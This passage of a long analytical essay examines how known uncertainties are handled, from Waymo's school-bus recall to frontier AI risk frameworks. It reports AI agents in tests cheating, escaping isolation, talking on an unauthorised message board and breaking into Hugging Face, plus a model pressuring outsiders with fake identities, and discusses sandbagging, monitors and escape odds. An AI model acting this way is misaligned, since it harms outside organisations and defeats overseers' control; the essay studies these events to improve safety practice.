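| **Known** | A bus stops ahead in daylight and the car waits | The car misses a stop arm in low sun |
| **Unknown** | An unfamiliar pattern of flashing lights, for which the car would wait | An unfamiliar pattern of flashing lights, which the car would ignore |

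Engineers can treat a known hazardous scenario by improving the system or by narrowing its operational design domain. They look for unknown ones by analysing the sensors' weaknesses, varying scenarios in simulation and driving long distances on different roads, and can then treat those they find in the same way. Before release, the company must set a criterion for the remaining risk and a target for how much testing will be used to show that the system meets it. After release, engineers keep looking for hazardous scenarios in data from the cars in service.

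Nobody can count the unknown scenarios, but statisticians have a simple estimate of how often new ones will turn up, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Suppose engineers sort 10,000 encounters with school buses into types, and 40 of the types occur only once. The probability that the next encounter will be of a new type is then about

40/10,000 = 0.004

or one in 250. A fleet that met 3,000 buses a week would meet about 12 new types of encounter every week. The answer depends on how finely the engineers define a type, and it gives no indication of how many new types are dangerous.

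The sorting is also valid for only one version of the software, so engineers have to recheck even the safe group after retraining.

### Safety cases and performance indicators

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies this kind of analysis to learned components. A company must turn a requirement for the vehicle into measurable requirements for the model, specify what the data must contain, and check the data for gaps and wrong labels. The company then tests the trained model and argues from the evidence that the remaining errors do not create an unreasonable risk. The document also covers monitoring and retraining after release. It sets no general limit on errors, so each company must justify its own.

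UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. One claim might be that the car stays stopped for a school bus while its stop arm is out. The standard lists many subjects the argument must address and calls for independent assessment, but it contains no driving test with a pass mark.

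A safety case can look convincing on the day of release and become false later. UL 4600 therefore requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to the claims in the case, with thresholds that show when a claim has failed. Suppose a company claims that its cars pass a stopped bus in no more than one encounter in 10,000. With 3,000 encounters a week, it should see 0.3 violations a week on average. The probability of three or more in one week would be

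1 − e⁻⁰·³ × (1 + 0.3 + 0.3²/2) ≈ 0.004

so three violations in a week would be strong evidence against the claim, even if nobody was hurt. If the company has also written down who must then act and what they must do, the indicator meets the working test for formal treatment.

### Waymo and the school buses

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the fault came from a bad interaction between two features. Waymo had designed its cars to get out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. The August release changed how the software predicted the intentions of other road users. With the new predictions, the software could classify a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as an obstacle to that bus, and the car would move off to clear the way. The feature for clearing the way had not caused this behaviour before the change.

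| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the faulty release, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September |
| 22 September | A Waymo car in Atlanta drives around a bus near children who are getting off |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee approves a fix outside the normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix in all affected cars |
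| 20 November | Austin's school district reports 19 violations since the start of the school year |
| 1 December | Waymo receives its 20th citation in Austin |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | Another car passes a bus in Austin |
| 23 January | The NTSB opens an investigation |
| 6 November | NHTSA begins to examine whether the fix was adequate |

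Waymo found its first known case through its own monitoring, also on 22 September, and its engineers noticed in October that such events were increasing. NHTSA's investigation began with a media report. In the record that opened it, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency judged it highly likely that there had been other cases, because the fleet was covering about two million miles a week.

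Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter from the school district's lawyers, reported that five of the 19 violations happened after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about software updates. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Some of the five may have involved cars still running the old software, since the rollout lasted until 17 November. That cannot explain the violation on 1 December, reported in Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*.

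The December recall covered software from the August release up to the November one, and every affected car had already received the update, so the recall did not bring a second fix. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Philip Koopman, who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years and led the drafting of UL 4600, counts the update and the recall as two failed attempts. By Waymo's account, they were the same change.

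His other, stronger objection is that in many of the videos the car did not visibly stop or even slow down, which does not fit a fault that makes a waiting car set off too soon. There also seem to have been other causes. Waymo attributed 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, while Austin alone had counted 19 violations by 20 November. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reported that schools in Atlanta had recorded nine since May 2025. Any that happened before the August release must have had a different cause.

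### Why a fix is a hypothesis

A change to learned software is harder to check than a replaced brake disc, where anyone can see that the crack has gone. The engineers are predicting that they have found the cause of the problem, that the change will remove it on roads they have not tested, and that the change will do no harm elsewhere. A car changed to wait longer behind a bus might also wait when it should clear the way for an ambulance. Even if all these predictions are correct, cars may keep passing buses for another reason.

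The violation on 12 January had a different cause. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus. Better recognition of buses might have made the question unnecessary, but the November fix, as Waymo described it, did not address wrong answers from remote assistants. A test of the whole system would have had to include them.

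Waymo reported that it had validated the fix before installing it, and it released the new version in stages. These are sensible precautions. But after the rollout, Waymo was still working with the Austin district to collect data on different light patterns, which suggests that its tests may not have covered all of them.

Austin's records offer a rough test of the result. The district's letter gave an average of 1.5 violations a week. Five more followed between the letter and mid-January, a period with about five school weeks. If the fix had made no difference, the expected number would be

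1.5 × 5 = 7.5

and the probability of seeing five or fewer would be about 0.24. If it had prevented nine violations in ten, the expected number would be only 0.75, and the probability of five or more would be about 0.001. The count is therefore compatible with no improvement or a moderate one, but it is very hard to reconcile with a near-complete cure. This assumes that violations are independent and that the cars met about as many buses as before.

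Waymo could have announced such a test before the rollout. At the old rate, the chance of two school weeks without a violation in Austin was about 5% (e⁻³), so two such weeks would have been good evidence of some improvement. But a violation occurred exactly two weeks after the rollout ended. Nine days later, Waymo filed its recall report, which listed the November update as the remedy.

Performance may have improved greatly since then. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes Waymo as saying it had received no citations since March 2026. If Austin continued to record and cite every violation, about 20 school weeks without a citation would show with 95% confidence that the violation rate had fallen below 0.15 a week, a tenth of the old figure. But the improvement would have come months after the November fix,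 so later changes to the software or to remote assistance probably account for much of it.

### A good crash record and a failure at one kind of stop

Waymo answers its critics with its overall record. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reported that the company claims twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, a reduction of about 92%. Waymo researchers Kusano and colleagues (*Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025) found the same reduction over 56.7 million driverless miles. They compared the cars' crashes per mile with human crash rates from police records in the same cities, after adjusting the human rates for where Waymo's cars drive and for unreported crashes.

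The adjustments alone are unlikely to explain a reduction this large, although a study by independent researchers would strengthen the evidence. The data are less informative about deaths. US drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one death over the distance studied.

The study is also poor evidence about the school buses. Its data end in January 2025, seven months before the faulty release, and combine the records of many software versions. None of the bus violations led to a collision, so they would not have appeared in its crash rates even if the data had covered them. The lack of collisions may be partly due to luck or to the sensors, which Waymo says could still detect and avoid children. Twenty-four violations without a collision are compatible with a collision risk as high as 12% per violation.

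A city deciding whether to allow robotaxis at all should give their crash record a lot of weight. To decide whether they should drive near school buses, the city needs to know the share of encounters in which they pass a bus illegally, and the same share for human drivers.

Neither side has offered that comparison. In a statement to CBS News (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, claimed that its cars perform better around school buses than human drivers, but he gave no rate for either. Koopman compared 24 violations by about 200 Waymo cars in Austin, or 12 per 100 cars, with roughly one per 100 human drivers, but did not account for distance driven. NHTSA estimates that Waymo's 2,000 cars drive two million miles a week, or about 1,000 miles each, which is perhaps four times as far as a private car.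 Adjusting for this would reduce the gap from twelvefold to about threefold.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required Waymo to state how many stopped school buses each car had encountered, a count needed to calculate an incident rate. It also asked for the software version in every incident and the criteria under which a remote assistant could let a car proceed.

### Driving less until the fix works

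Austin's school district wanted Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). According to the district, Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and refused to stop.

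There is a case for refusing the district's request. Agreeing would have stopped Waymo's cars for more than eight hours every school day, and many passengers would have taken cars with human drivers instead. If Waymo's cars really do injure far fewer pedestrians, stopping them could have caused more injuries than it prevented. But Waymo could have taken smaller steps. Koopman suggested that its cars avoid scheduled bus stops near their pick-up times, or treat every stopped school bus as if it were loading. He thought Waymo should have removed stopped school buses from its operational design domain until it had evidence that its cars could handle them.

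Waymo used this method for two other faults in 2026. Its cars could slow down for a flooded road and then drive into the water. While engineers worked on a remedy, Waymo restricted operations in bad weather and updated its maps, according to NHTSA's reply to the recall (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo later restricted freeway driving because its cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways. It began to install a fix on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June, according to the recall listing *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). In both cases, the restrictions protected passengers even if the first fix was wrong.

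### What a recall controls

Recalls suit cars with many owners, who need to hear about a defect and bring their cars in for repair. Waymo owns its fleet and can update it remotely, so a recall may do little to speed up the repair. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), for an earlier recall, was filed in May 2025 and covered software older than the November 2024 release.

A recall still creates a public description of the defect and lets NHTSA check the remedy. In November 2026, the agency closed its first investigation and opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), it had found that most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA will examine the causes of the later incidents and whether the fix was adequate. The query could lead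 to another recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed. The blog Bot Mutiny, which examined the filing, reported that NHTSA had marked the total number of incidents as confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate.

The query began almost a year after the rollout. A recall report for learned software could include the violation rate the company expects after the fix, how it will measure that rate, and when it will publish the result. The regulator would then have a criterion for judging the fix and a planned review from the start. Waymo favours further discussion of how recalls should work for software that companies can update, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*.

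### The United Nations regulation

Many countries outside the US require approval before a manufacturer can sell a type of vehicle, and they recognise one another's approvals under a 1958 UN agreement. A UN working party approved a draft regulation on automated driving systems in January 2026 and sent it to the UN's forum on vehicle regulations for a vote in June. Countries have six months to object after the UN notifies them of a new regulation, so this one could not take effect before about the start of 2027. The working party also drafted a parallel global technical regulation for countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the US, which does not belong to the 1958 agreement.

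Under the draft, an automated system should be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer must have a safety management system (SMS) and a safety case for the vehicle. The approval authority audits the SMS, examines the safety case and checks it with tests on tracks and public roads. Once the vehicles are in use, the manufacturer must monitor them, report serious safety events promptly and send periodic reports on their performance. The authority can then compare the safety case with what happens on the road.

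When an update changes the system's behaviour, the manufacturer must assess the effect on safety and revise the evidence in its safety case. If the change affects the approval, the manufacturer must notify the authority, which can let the approval stand, extend it or require more tests. Separately, UN Regulation No. 156 already requires manufacturers to record software versions and to determine whether an update affects an approved system before installing it.

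Waymo's August release would have been hard to assess under these rules. It changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions and left the feature for yielding to priority vehicles in place. An engineer who assessed only the changed part might have seen no reason to mention school buses. To catch the fault before release, Waymo would probably have had to rerun its school-bus scenarios with the complete new version, including those the old version had always handled correctly.

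## Frontier AI developers and borrowed safety methods

Waymo's software only drives cars, so its engineers can at least list the situations it will meet. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models, can write programs, answer medical questions or look for security flaws, and their developers cannot predict everything users will ask of them. Many also work as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own by running code and using other tools.

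Developers disclose some of what they do not know about a new model in its system card, a document that describes the model's tests, safeguards and known limitations. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that developers use such documents unevenly and that most do not systematically list the ways people might misuse a model. A developer also needs a separate rule that requires action on known limitations, because even an accurate list does not oblige anyone to act.

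### Which uncertainties trigger an action

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a rule of this kind. It covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars and tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

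OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the test results and recommends safeguards. Senior management makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it. But OpenAI specifies much firmer actions for some uncertainties than for others.

| Known uncertainty | What the framework calls for |
|---|---|
| The model may be able to attack many well-defended systems without human help | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
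| The model may perform worse in tests than it could ("sandbagging") | A "potential response": test in a way that overcomes this, or assume a cautiously high score |
| The model may carry out a long series of harmful actions that nobody directed | A "potential response": report on the safeguards against this if the model has reached High or Critical |
| Users may later get more out of the model than the testers did | Treat test results as a lower bound and reassess "as needed" |

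Only the first row's entry has a threshold with a definite consequence, partly because OpenAI formally tracks an ability only if it can measure it. This is sensible, since nobody can enforce a threshold they cannot measure, but the dangers OpenAI understands least therefore tend to get the weakest rules.

### "Cannot rule out"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. It based this judgment on preliminary tests and expert assessments, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI acted on less evidence than its framework calls for, which requires extra safeguards for models that have reached Critical or that OpenAI expects to reach it.

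The wording can determine whether a developer has to act. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it can break into a test system in at least 10% of attempts, and the model succeeds once in 20 attempts. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 0.1% to 25%, so the true rate may be well below 10% or well above it. A developer that waits for proof of danger can carry on, but one that must rule the danger out has to act.

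The second developer treats weak knowledge as a reason for caution, as the Norwegian offshore industry does in its rule for acceptance criteria. That developer also has a reason to run more tests, because it can lift the restriction only with better evidence, whereas the first developer could avoid restrictions by testing less.

The rule still needs a standard for how sure the developer must be. No test can rule out a dangerous ability with certainty, because somebody might later find better tools or instructions for the model. OpenAI gave no level of confidence in August, so another company could adopt the same wording and accept much weaker evidence.

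### What stopped, and what changed before release

OpenAI paused only the internal activities on Astra that fell short of its new security requirements. It had already paused other work after an incident in July, when agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

| Work | Restriction | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research clusters with code or internet tools | Paused immediately after the July incident | OpenAI reviewed each workload before letting it resume |
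| Reinforcement learning for the latest models meant for release | Paused for two weeks | Smaller-scale work resumed under stricter controls |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold for longer | Restarted on 28 August |
| Astra work that did not meet the new requirements | Paused from 7 August | Much of it was still on hold on 18 August |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down, so the "cannot rule out" rule does not fully explain the slowdown.

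On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and had turned them into working attacks. OpenAI nevertheless judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It had trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests, added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions, and initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. These safeguards may also interrupt ordinary users' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

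In OpenAI's tests with people's attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If ten attempts were independent, the probability that at least one would get past the model's refusals would be

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

OpenAI therefore also relies on other layers, such as programs that check conversations and stricter limits for suspicious accounts. The 59% is a reason to have those layers, but it is not an estimate of how often attacks will succeed.

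It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule. At Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified standards for safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would "slow down" development, as the framework required. OpenAI may have regarded its new security requirements as the missing standards, in which case it could continue any work that met them. But in 2025 it had written that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and on 18 August it still described an update as a future step. Its announcements describe the new controls at length but don't specify a standard for judging whether the safeguards as a whole are sufficient.

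### Warnings before the July incident

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity test in an environment that should have been isolated. Nobody had told them to attack another company. By OpenAI's account, they were mainly looking for ways to cheat on the test. According to Fortune (2026), the break-in was mainly the work of an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release and has since deactivated.

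In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also broken into real systems during testing, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) noted. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that an Anthropic model had used fake online identities to pressure people outside a test, according to an article on the website of US Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

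OpenAI had several warnings. The table combines its own framework with Axios's report and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Capable models might get around isolation and monitoring | Required safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment" |
| Late May 2026 | A team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents going online without permission | The leaders who handled the July problems did not learn how significant this was |
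| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents | On-call staff decided not to stop the test |
| 5 July | An outage led to a formal security incident | Security staff made repairs, and testing resumed |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led to the discovery of the intrusion, about a week after it happened | OpenAI began stopping the tests and notified Hugging Face |

OpenAI had the general risk in a written policy and specific evidence of it in two different teams. Under the working test for formal treatment, it lacked an owner who would see both, and it had no criterion for stopping a test. The on-call staff had to decide for themselves how serious the June alert was. Boeing's engineers had at least recorded the slow pilot's reaction in one series of documents.

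OpenAI also had automated monitors that read an agent's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these tests. It had concentrated them on internal deployments and large training runs, which it considered riskier. The framework's wording may have encouraged this, since a test is not obviously a "large-scale internal deployment". Yet the tests combined agents skilled at hacking, reduced safeguards and some tasks that may have had no solution. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These were 22% of the tasks but 93% of those the agents discussed on their message board. Unsolved tasks are easy to identify in advance, so OpenAI could have required extra monitoring for them.

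### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitors detect a likely violation of an important security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

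The new rule applies the "cannot rule out" principle to a single run. In June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it, whereas under the new rule they would need a reason to let it continue. The rule specifies who is responsible, when they must act and what they must do, and OpenAI says it has also clarified who may approve a restart. The monitoring takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20% of the amount used by the activity it monitors.

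OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the test was not very hard because OpenAI already knew what behaviour to look for. False alarms could also weaken the rule. If the monitors checked 20,000 runs a day and wrongly raised the highest alarm in one run out of 5,000, staff would face four false alarms a day and might start dismissing alarms too quickly.

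Tests modelled on the incident gave better evidence about Astra itself. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI's announcement does not give the number of tests. If there were 100, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that Astra attempts such attacks in fewer than about 3% of cases, which would still allow up to 27 attempts over 898 tasks.

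Despite the new controls, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a restriction on internet access on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped the run and announced a further pause in training, testing and other tool use for its most capable models.

### How independent was the review?

OpenAI invited two outside organisations that study AI risks, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

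However, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. The sighting in May, the alert in June and the decision to continue testing all fell outside that period, so the public account of what OpenAI knew beforehand comes mainly from OpenAI. The company was fairly frank about its mistakes, but an aircraft manufacturer would not be allowed to set the period that accident investigators examine.

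METR has called for deeper investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, these should establish whether particular training reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause. METR acknowledges that the investigations could take weeks or months.

### Taking one hazard through STPA

Safety engineers have methods for finding this kind of gap before an accident. Aviation and car companies use one called system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control that can occur even when every component works as designed. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that AI developers' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for identifying hazards.

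Mylius applied STPA to a hypothetical AI agent working inside an AI company. He linked one possible error, staff shutting the agent down too late, to 12 of his 18 hazards. An analysis of the same error in a cybersecurity test might go as follows.

1. **Losses and hazards.** The loss to avoid is damage to an outside organisation. The hazard is that an agent under test can act on systems outside the test. Turned around, this becomes a constraint: an agent under test must not be able to act on outside systems.
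2. **Control structure.** The analysts draw a diagram of who controls what, and what information they receive. On-call staff can stop the test, but they depend on alerts from monitoring tools and reports from researchers.
3. **Unsafe control actions.** For each command in the diagram, the analysts consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. The table does this for the command to stop the test.
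4. **Loss scenarios.** They work out what could cause each unsafe action.

| Way in which the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Staff do not give it | They see an alert but take it for a minor fault |
| They give it when they should not | A false alarm ends a useful safety test |
| They give it too late | The agent has already reached another company |
| They keep it in force for the wrong length of time | They repair one weakness and restart the test without asking why the agent was looking for weaknesses |

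Staff might stop the test too late because the monitors do not cover it, because researchers have not reported unauthorised access they saw earlier, or because nobody is sure who has the authority to stop it. Each cause leads to a requirement. The test cannot start unless the monitors are running. Researchers must report any unauthorised access on the day they see it. The person on call may stop any test without asking a manager.

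Such a table is much easier to write after July 2026 than before, and a team working earlier could have filled it in without recognising which row mattered most. STPA also gives no probabilities, but there is some evidence that it is worth the effort. Mylius cites a pilot project at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. Doing the analysis before the service was built would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That estimate was made in hindsight, and the project was on ordinary software.

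STPA results can go into a hazard log, a running list of known hazards that records each one's owner, controls, evidence and status. Suppose OpenAI had opened an entry in May called "agents under test reach the internet", made the head of research security its owner, and required that person's approval for tests of this kind while the entry was open. The responders in June would have found the earlier sighting, and someone who knew about both would have decided whether to continue.

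### Putting numbers on a scenario

Developers publish many scores for what their models can do. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that these scores are inputs to a risk estimate, not estimates of risk. Most of these researchers work at SaferAI, which promotes risk management for AI. They say a risk model needs a scenario that leads step by step from a hazard to a harm, with estimates of each step's likelihood and severity. Nuclear analysts do something similar in a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA).

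Suppose a developer tests 1,000 agents at once, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a way out of its isolated environment. The probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

If half of these escapes led to an attack on another company, and staff stopped four out of five attacks in time, about one test in 100 would end in harm (0.095 × 0.5 × 0.2 ≈ 0.0095). The agents' ability to escape affects only the first number. The developer could reduce the other two with network restrictions and faster responses, without changing the model.

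Touzet and colleagues also warn against ignoring the links between events. If the 1,000 agents cannot communicate, the expected number that escape is 0.1. If the first one to escape tells all the others how, the expected number is about 95. The chance that at least one agent escapes is the same in both cases, but the possible damage is much greater in the second. Unauthorised communication between agents was central to the July incident.

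A new model could quickly invalidate the estimate. If its agents were ten times as likely to escape, the probability of at least one escape would rise from 9.5% to 63%.

### What AI safety cases leave out

Several developers and government researchers have also adopted the safety case, the structured argument that UL 4600 requires for autonomous vehicles. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute has published sketches of safety cases for frontier models.

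Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that this work has borrowed the name but left out much of the practice. All three are at the University of York, long a centre for safety case research. They make three main criticisms.

- AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to release a model. In older industries, a safety case starts with the design and continues until the system is retired.
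- They do not rest on a full process of identifying hazards, assessing and controlling them, and deciding how much risk is acceptable.
- Their arguments sometimes have gaps. In one published example, test evidence directly supports a claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument explaining why the evidence is enough.

Feakins and colleagues point out that engineers judge a jet engine's safety by the decisions made throughout its design as well as by its test results. Without a history of such decisions, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that approves a decision already made. Norway's petroleum regulator had found the same fault in companies' risk analyses.

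The July incident supports the first criticism. The main model was never meant for release, so a safety case about release would not have covered it. A safety case for the test environment, written before testing began, might have required someone to defend the claim that the agents could not get out.

Feakins and colleagues accept that some of the AI researchers discuss development as well as release, but think they do so too briefly. The field is also young, and its researchers describe much of their work as sketches. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators of the July incident, objects instead that writing a case for safety can distort developers' judgement, so he thinks they should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues also dislike documents that start from their conclusion, but they reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about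 risks.

### Do the methods transfer?

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that AI is too new for established safety methods. They examine disasters such as Chernobyl, Fukushima and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and argue that people generally knew about the hazards but organisations failed to act. Before the Challenger accident, for example, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that a rubber seal could fail in the cold. On this view, a company can improve safety through measures that don't depend on how the technology works: giving senior people clear responsibility, tracing each requirement to someone who must meet it, and examining near misses critically.

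Their argument fits the July incident well, although they chose disasters that illustrate it and did not count the times people raised similar concerns and no disaster followed. They are also sceptical of research on catastrophic risks from future AI, the main subject of OpenAI's framework.

Ziosi and colleagues also think risk management can help, but they describe where it does not fit frontier AI. Risk standards start with a system's intended use. A sign detector for aircraft, for example, has a stated list of airports and weather conditions, whereas a general-purpose model has no such limits, and its abilities depend on how people instruct it and which tools they connect. Researchers also have little agreement on how to assess these models, because the technology changes quickly.

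Another problem is the lack of failure data. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain that reported incidents could rise because AI has become more harmful, because more people use it, or because journalists pay more attention. They searched a public database for cases in which chatbots had encouraged users' thoughts of self-harm or failed to discourage them, and counted two in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Most of the increase probably came from a few entries that each summarised many cases, so it is weak evidence that chatbots became more dangerous. AI developers cannot calculate a failure rate from records like these. Norway's offshore industry, which has received no reports of AI incidents, cannot calculate one either.

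Some researchers have contributed to both sides of the dispute. Mylius proposes STPA for AI and is also an author of the paper on missing data, and Henry Papadatos worked on both the risk models and the list of open problems. Whether a method transfers depends on what it requires. A rule for stopping a test requires an owner and a threshold but no failure rate, and an outside review requires access. A target such as one accident in a million years requires data that nobody has.

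The objection about unlimited use is also weaker inside a developer's own laboratory. A developer cannot list everything people will do with a model once it is on sale, but in a cybersecurity test it chooses the tasks, tools, network connections and number of agents. The July incident happened in this kind of setting, where the borrowed methods should have worked relatively well.

### Voluntary pauses and legal duties

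A threshold has little effect if the company can change the required action when that action becomes burdensome. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

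The case for this change is that if one careful company pauses, less careful companies may build the most capable models, which could make the world less safe. But the new condition makes a pause depend on a judgement about rivals, and a company in a close race can nearly always say that its lead is too small. The new policy does require the company to publish risk reports, which keep the uncertainty visible even where they do not stop the work.

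OpenAI's framework has a narrower exception. If another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must say so publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026 suggest that a leading company can delay some work for a few weeks, but they are not good evidence that it could stop for a year.

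Laws could make such duties harder to drop, but so far they mostly concern reporting. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents. California requires the largest developers to report incidents, and New York's reporting requirement starts in 2027. Mengesha and colleagues found that both state laws cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, and do not require public disclosure. A near miss like the one in late May could easily fall outside them. Authorities can still investigate when no specific reporting duty applies. After the July incident, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states asked it to preserve documents.

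Rules on outside review are looser. California's law requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a model's catastrophic risks, but does not require them to hire any. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for independent evaluators for the riskiest models, with exceptions. Under OpenAI's framework, the company will work with outside testers if it decides that a model needs deeper testing and if they are "available and feasible". In nuclear power and aviation, a regulator can insist on seeing the evidence before it lets a company proceed.

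## Why known uncertainties stay informal, and when they should

A regulator can demand evidence only about problems it knows of. The FAA apparently never heard about the pilot who reacted too slowly in Boeing's simulator, although Boeing's engineers recorded the result six times. Organisation researchers have several explanations for why people leave known uncertainties out of the formal system. Some also argue that certain uncertainties should stay out of it, because skilled people can handle them better than any rule.

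### Normalisation of deviance

In 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past an O-ring, a rubber seal in a joint of one of the booster rockets. NASA had known for years that gas was eroding these seals. In 2003, Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. NASA had also long known that foam was coming loose during launches.

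In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan blames both accidents on what she calls the normalisation of deviance. The shuttle's designers had expected neither erosion nor falling foam, so the first cases were deviations from the design. Each time, engineers analysed the damage and concluded that the shuttle could fly with it, and that conclusion became the starting point for the next analysis. Vaughan does not think anyone was hiding the problems. People throughout NASA knew about them and believed they had followed the rules.

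An invented rule illustrates how far small steps can lead. Suppose engineers accept erosion up to 20% deeper than the worst that has come back safely. After ten flights that each reach the limit, they accept

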